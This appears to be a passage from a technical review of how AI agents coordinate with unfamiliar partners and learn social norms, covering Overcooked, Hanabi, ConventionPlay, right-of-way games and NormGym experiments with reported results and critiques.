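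Benintendi and colleagues also used a foraging game in which two agents had to collect each apple together. With strangers, MATE scored 0.446 and self-play 0.229. In a cooking game where only one agent could see the recipe, MATE averaged 132.2 with strangers and other-play 116.8. A third approach, from *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), encourages agents to act more randomly during training so that separate runs don't commit to different conventions. It averaged 125.3 in the cooking game, but its results varied so much between runs that MATE's lead over it could be chance.

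The agents in the card game are much like Crawford and Haller's players. They meet without a convention and make one for the occasion from what each sees the other do. But MATE gives them a direct view of part of each other's network, which a person or another company's robot would not provide. During training, MATE also needs software that picks out the relevant objects, so a designer has already decided what the agents should notice. Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with artificial partners, and it is still unknown whether an agent could use a person's gaze in the same way.

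## Adapting to an unfamiliar teammate

The agents in the last section had to fix their policies before they met a partner, but in most real teamwork a newcomer can watch a colleague, try something and see how she responds. An agent that joins teammates it has never met, with nothing agreed beforehand, has to adapt to them. Peter Stone and colleagues named this problem ad hoc teamwork in 2010. The teammates may be people or agents that learned by a different method, whereas zero-shot coordination assumes that both sides used the same learning rule.

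Much of the research uses a purpose-built version of the video game Overcooked from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. One of the kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a loop. The cooks do equally well if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they go opposite ways. This is the two-driver game again, except that the players meet the same partner many times.

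### Working out which convention a partner follows

An agent can prepare a list of types, which are policies that a partner might be following, and use the partner's actions to work out which one fits. Write *P*(*k*) for the probability the agent gives to type *k* at the start, and π*ₖ*(*s*, *a*) for the probability that this type takes action *a* in state *s*. After *t* observed actions, Bayes' rule gives

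$$P(k \mid \text{observations}) = \frac{P(k)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi_k(s_\tau,a_\tau)}{\sum_j P(j)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi_j(s_\tau,a_\tau)}.$$

Suppose the agent considers two types of cook in the ring. One goes clockwise on 90% of trips and the other on 10%, and the agent initially thinks them equally likely. After one clockwise trip, the probability of the clockwise type is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. After a second, it is 98.8%. If the second trip had been anticlockwise, it would have returned to 50%. The agent's best response is to go in whichever direction the cook is more likely to go.

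An equilibrium learner can work in the same way, by solving the game and using its equilibria as the types. Under Premise 2, the list of types will be short enough for a few observations to identify the partner's convention. But the method works only if that convention is on the list.

Suppose the cook goes clockwise when she carries an onion and anticlockwise when she carries a soup. Each soup takes three onion trips and one delivery, so the agent sees three clockwise trips for every anticlockwise one. After one soup, the agent assigns a 98.8% probability to her being the clockwise type, and after two, over 99.9%. This probability rises with each soup, but the agent still blocks her on every delivery.

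The formula goes wrong because it only compares the types with one another. An agent could also check whether even the best type fits the cook's behaviour well. Over ten soups, a cook of the clockwise type should make about four anticlockwise trips, and this cook makes ten. A clockwise type would make ten or more only about one time in 200, so the agent would have good reason to think its list was missing a type. To add the right one, it would still need to notice that what she is carrying affects which way she goes.

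### Practising with a copy of people

Most agents that play Overcooked don't calculate these probabilities explicitly. They practise with a set of partners and learn by trial and error how to respond to them, so the choice of practice partners replaces the list of types.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a clone of the players on half of the games. Then they used reinforcement learning to find a best response to the clone. Like BRBot in Diplomacy, the resulting agent was trained using the payoffs but without assuming that people play an equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues contrast their method with Lerer and Peysakhovich's on this point.

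In the human trial, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone earned significantly more than agents trained by self-play or together in a small population. It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two, which were the kitchens where the clone was a poor model of human play. In some kitchens, it also did better with people than people did with one another.

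In the ring, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent tended to follow the person's choice of route when it carried onions, but when it took a plate to the pot, it took the shorter path regardless of the person's route. People adapted too, for example by learning not to stand where an agent always walked. The clone never adapts, so an agent trained with it cannot learn that a partner might adapt.

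These results concern new partners only. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen and tested it there.

### Practising with many artificial partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced the human clone with a varied population of artificial cooks. They call this method fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents might settle on different conventions, and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training, to represent different levels of skill. Then they trained a new agent to play well with all 96. These partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

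Because the new agent's network had a memory, it could learn to do something like belief updating, using a partner's earlier moves in the game to choose its next move.

In the trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and earned ten cents for each dish. Their bonuses averaged $6.74, or roughly three dishes per game across all the agents. People served significantly more dishes with a fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a human clone as in Carroll's experiment. They also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The clone was somewhat disadvantaged in that comparison because Strouse and colleagues had a third less human data for each kitchen than Carroll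 and colleagues.

Leaving out the less skilled versions cut the number of dishes per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with a held-out clone of human players, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Adding more training partners helped much less, as going from four to 128 raised the number of dishes with the human clone from 8.4 to 10.8. Training with 32 expert partners evidently does not prepare an agent for a partner who hesitates or makes mistakes.

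A population can also lack a type of partner that matters to people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Self-play produces partners that make only onion soup, so an agent trained with them interferes with a person who dislikes onions and is trying to make tomato soup. An agent that listed all the good equilibria of the game would probably make the same mistake, because the engineer left the person's preference out of the payoffs.

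*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that trains partners to work badly with one another, so that each represents a different convention. In a test with people in Overcooked, it was the only method to score higher than an expert human partner, whose teams averaged 3.25. Ordinary self-play found a convention that suited only half of the situations in which the choice of convention mattered, which is some evidence that people follow different conventions in this game.

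All three of these studies are about new partners. Strouse's agents had trained in the same five kitchens in which people met them.

### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent trains only with a copy of itself, but the kitchen changes from game to game, and the software can generate about 10¹⁷ different ones.

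Jha and colleagues use a simple game to explain why training in new kitchens would prepare an agent for new partners. In the game, two agents must step onto different squares. If the squares never move, self-play agents can learn that one always goes up and the other down, and they fail with partners who learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every time, a rule about particular squares is useless, so it is better to watch where the partner is going. An agent trained this way scored 0.93 with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement it had never seen, compared with 0.955 for ideal play.

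However, the score with strangers fell to 0.40 in a harder version with four rewarded ways to pair up instead of two. This was still higher than fictitious co-play's 0.25, but the drop suggests that varied surroundings help less when a partner could be following any of several conventions.

Jha and colleagues tested their agent with 80 people, who played in one of two standard kitchens that had been kept out of its training. They compared it with a fictitious co-play agent and with E3T, which trains with a partly random copy of itself and learns to predict its partner's actions. Both of these agents had trained in the test kitchen. The new agent still scored significantly higher with people than the fictitious co-play agent did, but lower than E3T.

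People nevertheless found it the least frustrating and most adaptable partner, and it collided with them least often. After it had some extra training in the test kitchen, people rated it significantly above E3T overall. Jha and colleagues think it had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, which can lower the score when the person has a poor plan.

Agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T scored nothing when tested with artificial partners in 100 other new kitchens. These agents seem to have learned movements that suited one floor plan, such as going to the third square from the left, rather than how to make soup.

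So the trial tested Jha's agent with a new partner in a new kitchen, while the other two agents faced only a new partner. A new kitchen can change which strategies work well, so it is a harder test than an unfamiliar position in a familiar kitchen. It still isn't quite a new game in the sense used here, because the recipe, rules and points stay the same.

The first attempt to combine varied kitchens with varied partners went badly. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to their own training, the average score with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the combination needs larger networks and more training.

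### Whether Overcooked tests conventions

An agent can fail to coordinate with a stranger because the two follow different conventions, or because the stranger leads it into situations it never learned to handle. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues argue in *OvercookedV2* (2025) that most failures in Overcooked have the second cause.

A variation on Cat and Dog illustrates the difference. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons. Whichever one she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always guess the pet correctly without a convention. Self-play agents still fail with strangers, because each Bob has learned about only the few bulbs that his own Alice lights. A Bob who trained with an Alice that presses buttons at random guesses perfectly with everyone.

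To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play. At intervals they paired the agents with one another, saved some of the situations that came up, and used these as starting points for further training. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to develop a shared convention.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: strangers | With added situations: own partner | With added situations: strangers |
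|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the kitchens, unfamiliar teammates had no trouble coordinating even without the added situations. In Forced Coordination, the added situations removed nearly all of the loss in performance. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination.

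The conclusion is a little too strong for Coordination Ring. Scores with strangers doubled there, but they were still 71 points below scores with the agents' own partners, down from 118. Coordination Ring is also the kitchen with the most obvious choice between two conventions. In Counter Circuit, where cooks can also circulate in either direction, a gap of 44 points remained.

Even so, practising with a clone may help only because clones behave erratically and so expose the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but the critique's results make it more plausible. So does the importance of unskilled partners in Strouse's experiment. The human trials show that these agents cope better with people, but give little indication of how much of the improvement comes from recognising a partner's convention.

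Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens where conventions matter more. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and it can't tell its partner directly. It could put an ingredient on a counter as a signal, but the partner wouldn't know what it meant. Both cooks do find out whether each delivery was correct, so two strangers could work out a code as they went.

No method that Gessler and colleagues tried could adapt reliably to unfamiliar partners. In the simpler of these kitchens, self-play agents averaged 145 with their own partners and −81 with strangers. Scores could be negative because wrong deliveries lost points. Other-play averaged −3 with strangers and fictitious co-play averaged 6. In the larger kitchen, fictitious co-play did best with strangers but averaged only 23. The population of practice partners was fairly small, so more partners might improve the results.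 The researchers expect off-belief learning to do poorly here too, because the cooks have no signal with a built-in meaning.

This is a purer test of ad hoc teamwork than the original game, because an agent can't succeed by preparing a list of codes and recognising which one its partner uses. A partner who is also new to the situation has no code yet.

### A test with human conventions in Hanabi

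The codes in those kitchens are artificial, but the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), or AH2AC2, tests agents on conventions that people developed for Hanabi. All its games come from hanab.live players who follow the H-group conventions, the site's published system of hints.

The organisers released 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, which researchers can use to prepare an agent. The organisers also trained artificial stand-ins for human players on a much larger, unreleased collection. Each entrant registers in advance and gets 1,000 games with the stand-ins, which run on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. An optional second part measures how well an agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

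The benchmark therefore ranks methods by how well they work with partners they could study only through a limited number of recordings, which suits methods like human-regularised search. It tests agents with new partners in a familiar game. Since all the partners follow one system, it also provides little evidence about whether an agent could tell two systems apart.

The scores also depend on how closely the stand-ins match human play. The stand-ins learned from far more games than Fukushima and Puphal's human clone and may have kept more of the rare conventions. If they lost some, an agent that had mastered those conventions would not score higher for it and might score lower.

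### Keeping the game and the partner apart

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built an agent that, unlike those discussed so far, stores what it has learned about the game separately from what it has learned about a partner. It comes closest to treating a convention as a replaceable solution, because its designers can swap the convention and keep the rest.

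The agent's network has one module for the task and a separate module for each partner. The task module looks at the state *s* and produces two things: a set of probabilities *gᵗ*(*a* | *s*) for the agent's own actions, and a summary *z* of the situation. The module for partner *i* uses the summary to produce a second set of probabilities, *gᵢᵖ*(*a* | *z*). The agent's policy with that partner multiplies the two:

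$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z_i}\,g^t(a\mid s)\,g_i^p(a\mid z),$$

where *Zᵢ* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Nothing in the formula forces the task module to learn only about the task. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training,

$$D(s)=\sum_a\Big|\,g^t(a\mid s)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)\Big|,$$

which pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's policies with all *n* partners. If every partner calls for the same action in some state, the average puts nearly all its weight on that action, which suggests that the task itself requires it. If different partners call for different actions, the average is spread over the workable options.

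In the ring kitchen, for example, the task module might assign probabilities of 49% to clockwise, 49% to anticlockwise and 2% to standing still. The module for a partner called Ana might assign 90%, 5% and 5%. Multiplying the two sets and rescaling gives about 94.5%, 5.3% and 0.2%. When the agent meets Ben, it keeps the task module and starts a new partner module with no preference. It tries both directions and hardly ever stands still, so it only has to learn which way Ben goes.

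The agent can also adapt to a changed task with familiar partners. It practises the task with some of them, adjusting only the task module and holding its modules for those partners fixed. It can then combine the updated task module with its modules for the other familiar partners and play the changed task with them without further practice.

This only works if partners keep their conventions when the task changes. Shih and colleagues tested that with 23 pairs of people. In each of three situations, both players chose one of four options and scored a point if they picked the same good one. After five tries, each pair moved on to a second task. One situation in the new task had the same two good options as before, and most pairs matched there on the first try. They did much worse in a situation where the two good options were a new combination. People evidently relied on the precedent where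 it applied and had little to guide them elsewhere.

Shih and colleagues tested adaptation to new partners in a version of this matching game, a task where two players arrange coloured blocks, and a small version of Hanabi. Agents trained with the penalty generally adapted fastest. The researchers tested new tasks with old partners only in the first two games, where the agent trained with the penalty did better than a similar one trained without it.

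The evidence about new tasks is limited. Shih and colleagues programmed the partners to keep the same convention wherever the situation was unchanged, so they assumed the behaviour that the human study was designed to test. In the matching game, only situations with a single good option changed, and the players didn't need a convention for those.

Their model also assumes that a partner's choice in one state is independent of her choice in another. If Ana goes clockwise with onions, the model gives no reason to expect her to go clockwise with soup. A neural network may extend the pattern anyway, but the theory behind the method doesn't require it to. The method can therefore transfer a convention to parts of a new game with the same payoffs, but it can't predict how drivers who keep left will go round their first roundabout. This gives little support to premise 3.

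### Learning when to lead

An agent that has trained only with fixed partners learns to follow them. This works poorly when the partner could also change and a better convention is available. Two agents trained this way may get stuck, each waiting for the other to commit.

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train an agent to find out whether its partner can be led. In an early version of the work, policies belong to the same convention if they do almost as well together as with copies of themselves, and to different conventions if they do clearly worse together. Researchers can then identify conventions from scores without understanding what the players are doing.

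Training has three stages:

1. Self-play produces a population of agents that each follow one convention. The method pairs them up and groups those with similar results.
2. It then trains a set of followers. Each practises with partners from some of the groups but not all, so it can adapt to several conventions and not to others.
3. The final agent practises with both the fixed agents and the followers. It can't see which kind of partner it has, so it has to infer this from how the partner responds.

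A small calculation shows when an agent should try to lead. Suppose a game has 20 rounds, and the partner is following a convention that earns 0.5 points a round when another would earn 1. An agent that follows at once earns 10 points. It could instead play the better convention for four rounds, earning nothing while the partner decides whether to switch. If he switches, the agent earns 16 points from the remaining 16 rounds. If he doesn't, the agent gives in and earns 8. Trying to lead is therefore worthwhile if the chance that he will switch is above one quarter.

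Sriraman and colleagues tested their agent in three games: a 20-round matching game, a game where two players have to meet at a landmark, and a manufacturing game where they divide up the steps. The table gives normalised scores for the versions in which every convention has a different value, using the better of two ways to group the policies.

| Game | Partner | ConventionPlay | Best of the other methods |
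|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching | Adaptable | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting | Fixed | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Meeting | Adaptable | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Manufacturing | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Manufacturing | Adaptable | 53.7 | 14.5 |

ConventionPlay's gains came mostly with adaptable partners. In the manufacturing game, the other methods often ended in the deadlock where neither player commits. In the matching game, when the partner stuck to the worst convention, ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for three to six rounds, while most other agents gave in after one to three. Sriraman and colleagues put the resulting loss with fixed partners at no more than 5%. The loss was larger in one version of the manufacturing game where only some conventions differed in value. There, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best alternative scored 81.3.

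An equilibrium learner of the kind described earlier, which only identifies the current convention, will keep hunting hare with a partner who would gladly hunt stag. ConventionPlay can discover that the partner is willing to change. However, it learned the possible conventions by training on the same game it later played, so the results cover new partners but not new games. All the partners were also artificial, and people may be less patient with a teammate who keeps trying to change how they work.

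Leading also depends on mistakes doing little harm and on the partner being free to switch. Two cooks can try going the other way round and lose only a few seconds if it doesn't work. A car can't safely test whether oncoming drivers would switch to keeping right, and a driver who agreed would still meet others who keep left.

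## Norms that are not solutions to a pure coordination game

In the two-driver game, nobody who understands the situation wants to break the rule. Many other norms restrain people who would gain by breaking them, which makes them the hard cases for premise 1, the claim that many norms are equilibria of coordination games. If a norm holds only because people punish breaches, a learner has to know about the punishments as well as the task. And if a group could enforce almost any rule, a learner can infer little about which rule it has from knowing that the group is in equilibrium.

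### Would people conform without sanctions?

Bicchieri's distinction suggests testing a norm by asking whether a person would still want to follow it if everyone else did and nobody would react to a breach, now or later. If she would, the norm works as a convention. If she would be tempted to break it, it is a social norm.

| Norm | What a person gets by breaking it alone, if nobody reacts | Kind |
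|---|---|---|
| Giving way at a one-lane bridge | A standoff or a crash | Convention, though each driver would rather go first |
| Queueing | Faster service | Social norm |
| Table manners | Confusion if she passes dishes the wrong way round, nothing if she holds her fork in the wrong hand | Some of each |
| Keeping a promise to help a neighbour move, after he has helped her | A free Saturday | Social norm |
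| Tenants stepping aside for landlords on a narrow path | A collision with a landlord who keeps walking | Convention, and an unfair one |

Several of these practices combine both kinds. Only the reactions of others stop people from walking to the front of a queue, but someone who has decided to queue wants to join wherever the others think the end is. Promises are mixed in another way, because some people would keep a promise even if nobody else kept theirs and nobody would ever find out. Their behaviour doesn't depend on what others do, so no equilibrium explains it.

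The unfair custom passes the test because a tenant who expects the landlord to keep walking does better to step aside, just as the landlord would if the custom were reversed. An equilibrium learner that joined this village would identify the custom correctly and could extend it to bridges and doorways, but the payoffs don't determine whether anyone should want it to.

The test's result also depends on when someone applies it. Guala and Mittone's experiment suggests that a pure convention can gain normative force after people have followed it for a while.

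### How sanctions create a coordination game

A standard defence of premise 1 is to include people's reactions in the game. Suppose that jumping a queue is worth 3 more to a customer than waiting her turn if nobody objects, and 5 less if someone does. If someone objects with probability *p*, jumping gains her 3(1 − *p*) − 5*p* on average, so she should wait whenever *p* is above 3/8.

That only moves the question to the people behind her, who have to decide whether to object. Suppose there are two of them. If both object, she goes to the back and each gains 2. If only one objects, she ignores him and he loses 1 in embarrassment.

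| | B objects | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A objects | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| A stays silent | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt. Both objecting is an equilibrium, and so is neither objecting. A should speak up if he thinks the probability that B will support him is more than one third. Queueing therefore does solve a coordination problem, but the problem is about enforcement.

The reply defends premise 1 but somewhat weakens premise 2, which relied on games having few equilibria. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) also treats norms as equilibria that a group sustains by sanctioning breaches. It adds, citing earlier work by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. For example, the two people in the queue could just as well join forces against anyone wearing a hat.

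Suppose a group can permit or forbid each of ten actions, which gives 1,024 possible sets of rules. The task's payoffs alone might make only a few of these stable, but strong enough enforcement makes all of them equilibria. A learner then cannot rule any out just by knowing that the group is in equilibrium. It can still use the payoffs to infer something about enforcement, since a rule that is tempting to break needs a more likely or heavier penalty to survive.

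### Rules that affect nobody

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, classify rules by whether compliance directly benefits anyone else. A speed limit is an "important" rule, in their terms, because obeying it makes other road users safer. A dress code is a "silly" rule because breaking it has no direct material effect on anyone, even if it offends people.

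The main example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him.

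A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might infer that arrows are for hitting animals and leave out the smoked feathers, which would break Awá norms. A machine that simply copied the Awá would keep the feathers dark and the arrows warm, so copying does better here than inferring goals. But that machine would have no way to tell which practices the Awá would mind it dropping.

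Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces rules at all. In their simulation, 100 agents meet in pairs. In each meeting, one agent is a bystander, and an outsider breaks a rule unless the bystander is the kind of agent that punishes breaches. If the rule is important, the other agent in the pair gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, nothing is at stake. The agents don't know how many of the others are punishers, so they learn from each meeting and leave the group if they come to think there are too few.

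Silly rules add meetings without replacing the important ones. If nine meetings in ten concern silly rules, an agent sees ten bystanders for every important meeting, and can learn how common punishers are while risking very little. Groups with many silly rules were better at surviving a false alarm about enforcement. They also broke up sooner when there really were too few punishers for membership to be worthwhile. These advantages held only if agents lost little by maintaining the rules. When punishers lost 0.02 per meeting by showing that they would punish, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

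Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found a related benefit among agents that learn by trial and error. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, agents foraged in a world where one kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came later, so they had trouble connecting it with the berry. They were better at learning to avoid the berry when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who did. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's returns further, apparently because it helped the agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general.

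Both studies make arbitrary rules seem more relevant to the norms that matter. They also describe rules that nobody could work out from the task alone. A newcomer who knew everything about berries would have no reason to avoid the harmless one until it saw somebody punished for eating it.

### A pedestrian, a vehicle and a conflict of interest

Right of way lies between the two-driver game and the queue, because both sides want to avoid a crash but each wants to go first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied it with a simple video game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on paths that cross. The players can change only their speed, and each game lasts about six seconds. The researchers recorded 96 people playing 3,456 games with each other.

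The vehicle and the pedestrian each start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 points are gone. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, both lose their points, and the vehicle is penalised 100 points and the pedestrian 150.

In a rough version of the game, each player makes one choice. We assume that two players who both hesitate use up their starting points and are equally likely to cross first, and we leave out the penalty for changing speed in all other cases. The vehicle's payoff is listed first.

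| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle goes | −100, −150 | 100, 50 |
| Vehicle yields | 50, 100 | 25, 25 |

The game has two equilibria without randomness. In one the vehicle goes first, and in the other the pedestrian does. Each player gets 50 more points in the equilibrium where they go first, but either is much better for both than a crash. The vehicle should go if it is more than 67% sure that the pedestrian will yield. The pedestrian has more to lose, so they need to be 73% sure that the vehicle will yield.

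In a third equilibrium both players randomise, with the pedestrian going 33% of the time and the vehicle 27%. Each must go just often enough to make the other indifferent between going and yielding, and the pedestrian has to go more often because the vehicle has less to lose and is harder to deter. People did the reverse, and the vehicle was more likely to cross first when neither side had a head start. They seem to have used the unequal penalties to decide who should yield, as drivers use the importance of a road.

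Yang and colleagues compared good games with bad ones and extracted three principles:

- *Outcome predictability*: it becomes clear early who will cross first. They measure this with a network that predicts the result from the players' movements.
- *Value alignment*: one player is assertive while the other gives way. They give each player an angle from 0° for selfish to 90° for altruistic, and in good games the two angles add up to about 90°.
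- *Advantage awareness*: the player with the better position, higher speed or smaller penalty tends to go first.

The angles reflect the players' speed more than their motives. When the two angles are added, the formula's terms for past progress cancel, and the sum is 90° whenever the players' current speeds, put on the same scale, average to the human mean. The sum is below 90° when their average speed is higher than that mean and above 90° when it is lower.

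Yang and colleagues think people get this right through an implicit alignment of preferences rather than explicit reasoning about Nash equilibria. That is plausible for a six-second game, but it is a claim about how people think. The principles still describe rather well what it takes to reach one of the two equilibria without a crash. One player goes and the other yields, both can predict this, and some difference between them settles who does which. An experiment in which agents played against their own copies supports this reading. The agents scored much worse without advantage awareness, since two identical players need some difference in their situations before they can take different roles.

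The researchers then put the principles into the prompt of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to reproduce its decisions and paired the network with 24 new participants. These pairs scored 43% more than pairs of people had, and nearly four times as much as pairs of a person and a network trained from the same model without the principles.

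The human pairs had averaged about 83 points a game, so the gain was about 36 points. A pair loses 250 points in a crash and can earn up to 150 for a smooth crossing, so preventing about one crash in every ten games would account for the whole gain.

Yang and colleagues also trained four agents to imitate the human games, one on all of the games and the others on progressively better selections. None did as well as the agent with the principles, and the one trained only on the best games did worst. This is probably due to the coverage problem described earlier. Nobody has to recover from a standoff in the best games, so an agent trained only on them never sees how to do it. These four agents played only against other artificial agents, so their scores can't be compared with the 43%.

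Yang and colleagues conclude that imitating trajectories can't recover the logic of human coordination. That conclusion is too strong, because the winning agent learned by the same imitation procedure as the others, but from a language model that had been given the principles. The experiment therefore compares two sets of demonstrations more than it compares imitation with another way of learning.

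The result also doesn't support equilibrium learning, because no agent in the study used the scoring rule and who usually goes first to work out which equilibrium people were playing. Several agents knew the payoffs and still had trouble. When the language models were given the full scoring rule but not the principles, three of the five raised the estimated risk of a collision without becoming any more likely to cross first. Telling the models to predict the other player's next move before acting hardly helped.

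An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the task reward alone scored fairly well with a mixture of artificial partners, but its partners did badly. Adding rewards based on the principles produced the highest scores, both for the agent and for the pairs it played in. However, that version was also rewarded for the other player's expected score and had twice the weight on collision risk, so the improvement can't be attributed to the principles alone.

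### Learning hidden norms from sanctions

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test what happens when a newcomer has to discover an arbitrary norm. An agent enters a small grid world, such as a café, with errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. Between five and nine other agents are doing the same. The community has one of 50 hidden norms. Some restrict where agents may go, for example by banning use of the left door. Others govern how agents move, the shape of the queue, or who may sit where. Agents can physically break the norm, but any agent that does gets a red cross that everyone can see.

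The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to work out the norm and write it down. It then takes this statement, which it can no longer revise, into new episodes in the café and in a layout it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes both errands without a violation.

| Newcomer | Success, familiar layout | Success, new layout |
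|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People (best attempt at each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The gap between 44.0% and 90.7% for the same model shows that most of the difficulty is finding the norm, since the model can usually follow it once somebody states it. The human figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but is a poor measure of average ability.

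The small drop in the new layout is encouraging for learners that state a norm as a rule, because a rule such as "Don't leave by the left door" applies to a library as easily as to a café. The new layout counts here as a new state, since the payoffs, the norm and the kind of community stay the same.

Reasoning about the payoffs can't reveal these norms. The prompt gives the model the whole reward function: 10 points for each errand, small penalties for time and collisions, and a penalty of 20 for breaking a social norm that the prompt doesn't describe. One violation cancels the reward for both errands, so obeying is worthwhile whichever norm is in force. All 50 candidate norms pass the equilibrium test equally well, so the learner can only find out which one to follow by observation.

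Knowing that a penalty exists can make an agent perform worse. Li and colleagues trained separate reinforcement learning agents on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of agent finished all its errands in the café. With them, it finished 10.7% and spent more than half its time standing still, which kept it from breaking a rule it hadn't understood.

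The language models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else get a cross, and hardly at all after they watched others behave acceptably. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule and drew no cross, but revised the belief only when it got a cross itself. The first of those moves was enough to refute the belief, because every violation in this world brings an immediate and public sanction. Human participants mostly reported relying on what happened to others, or on both that and their own experience.

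### Telling a norm from a habit

A model could do well in NormGym by copying whatever everyone does. To check for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time on six of them. It did worse on the other two, which banned the use of a particular door, and in one of these it interpreted the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

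The test is small and covers only norms that the model had already mastered. The models' written beliefs were also less accurate than their behaviour. Of the rules that Claude Opus 5 listed at the end of its time in the café, 43% had no basis in the norm.

Wynn and colleagues found much more indiscriminate copying in a different setting. A newcomer joins a group of language models that discuss exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", and otherwise reply "No response." A second model can edit that message to fit the norm it has inferred.

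When individual group members had quirks that nobody enforced, the editing models copied these quirks along with the norm. The better a model followed the norm, the more it copied the quirks. Models that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied the quirks somewhat less.

Copying everything is a reasonable policy when copying carries no penalty and missing the norm means exclusion. Wynn and colleagues therefore penalised copying by capping messages at 200 words and giving the other members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every model. With the strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, each fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues cite studies which found that children also copy pointless actions, but do so less when it puts them at a disadvantage.

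The sanctions probably explain much of the difference from NormGym. A red cross immediately marks a single move, whereas "No response" applies to a whole message and doesn't indicate what was wrong with it. Real communities often express disapproval through silence or avoidance, which is closer to "No response", the harder case.

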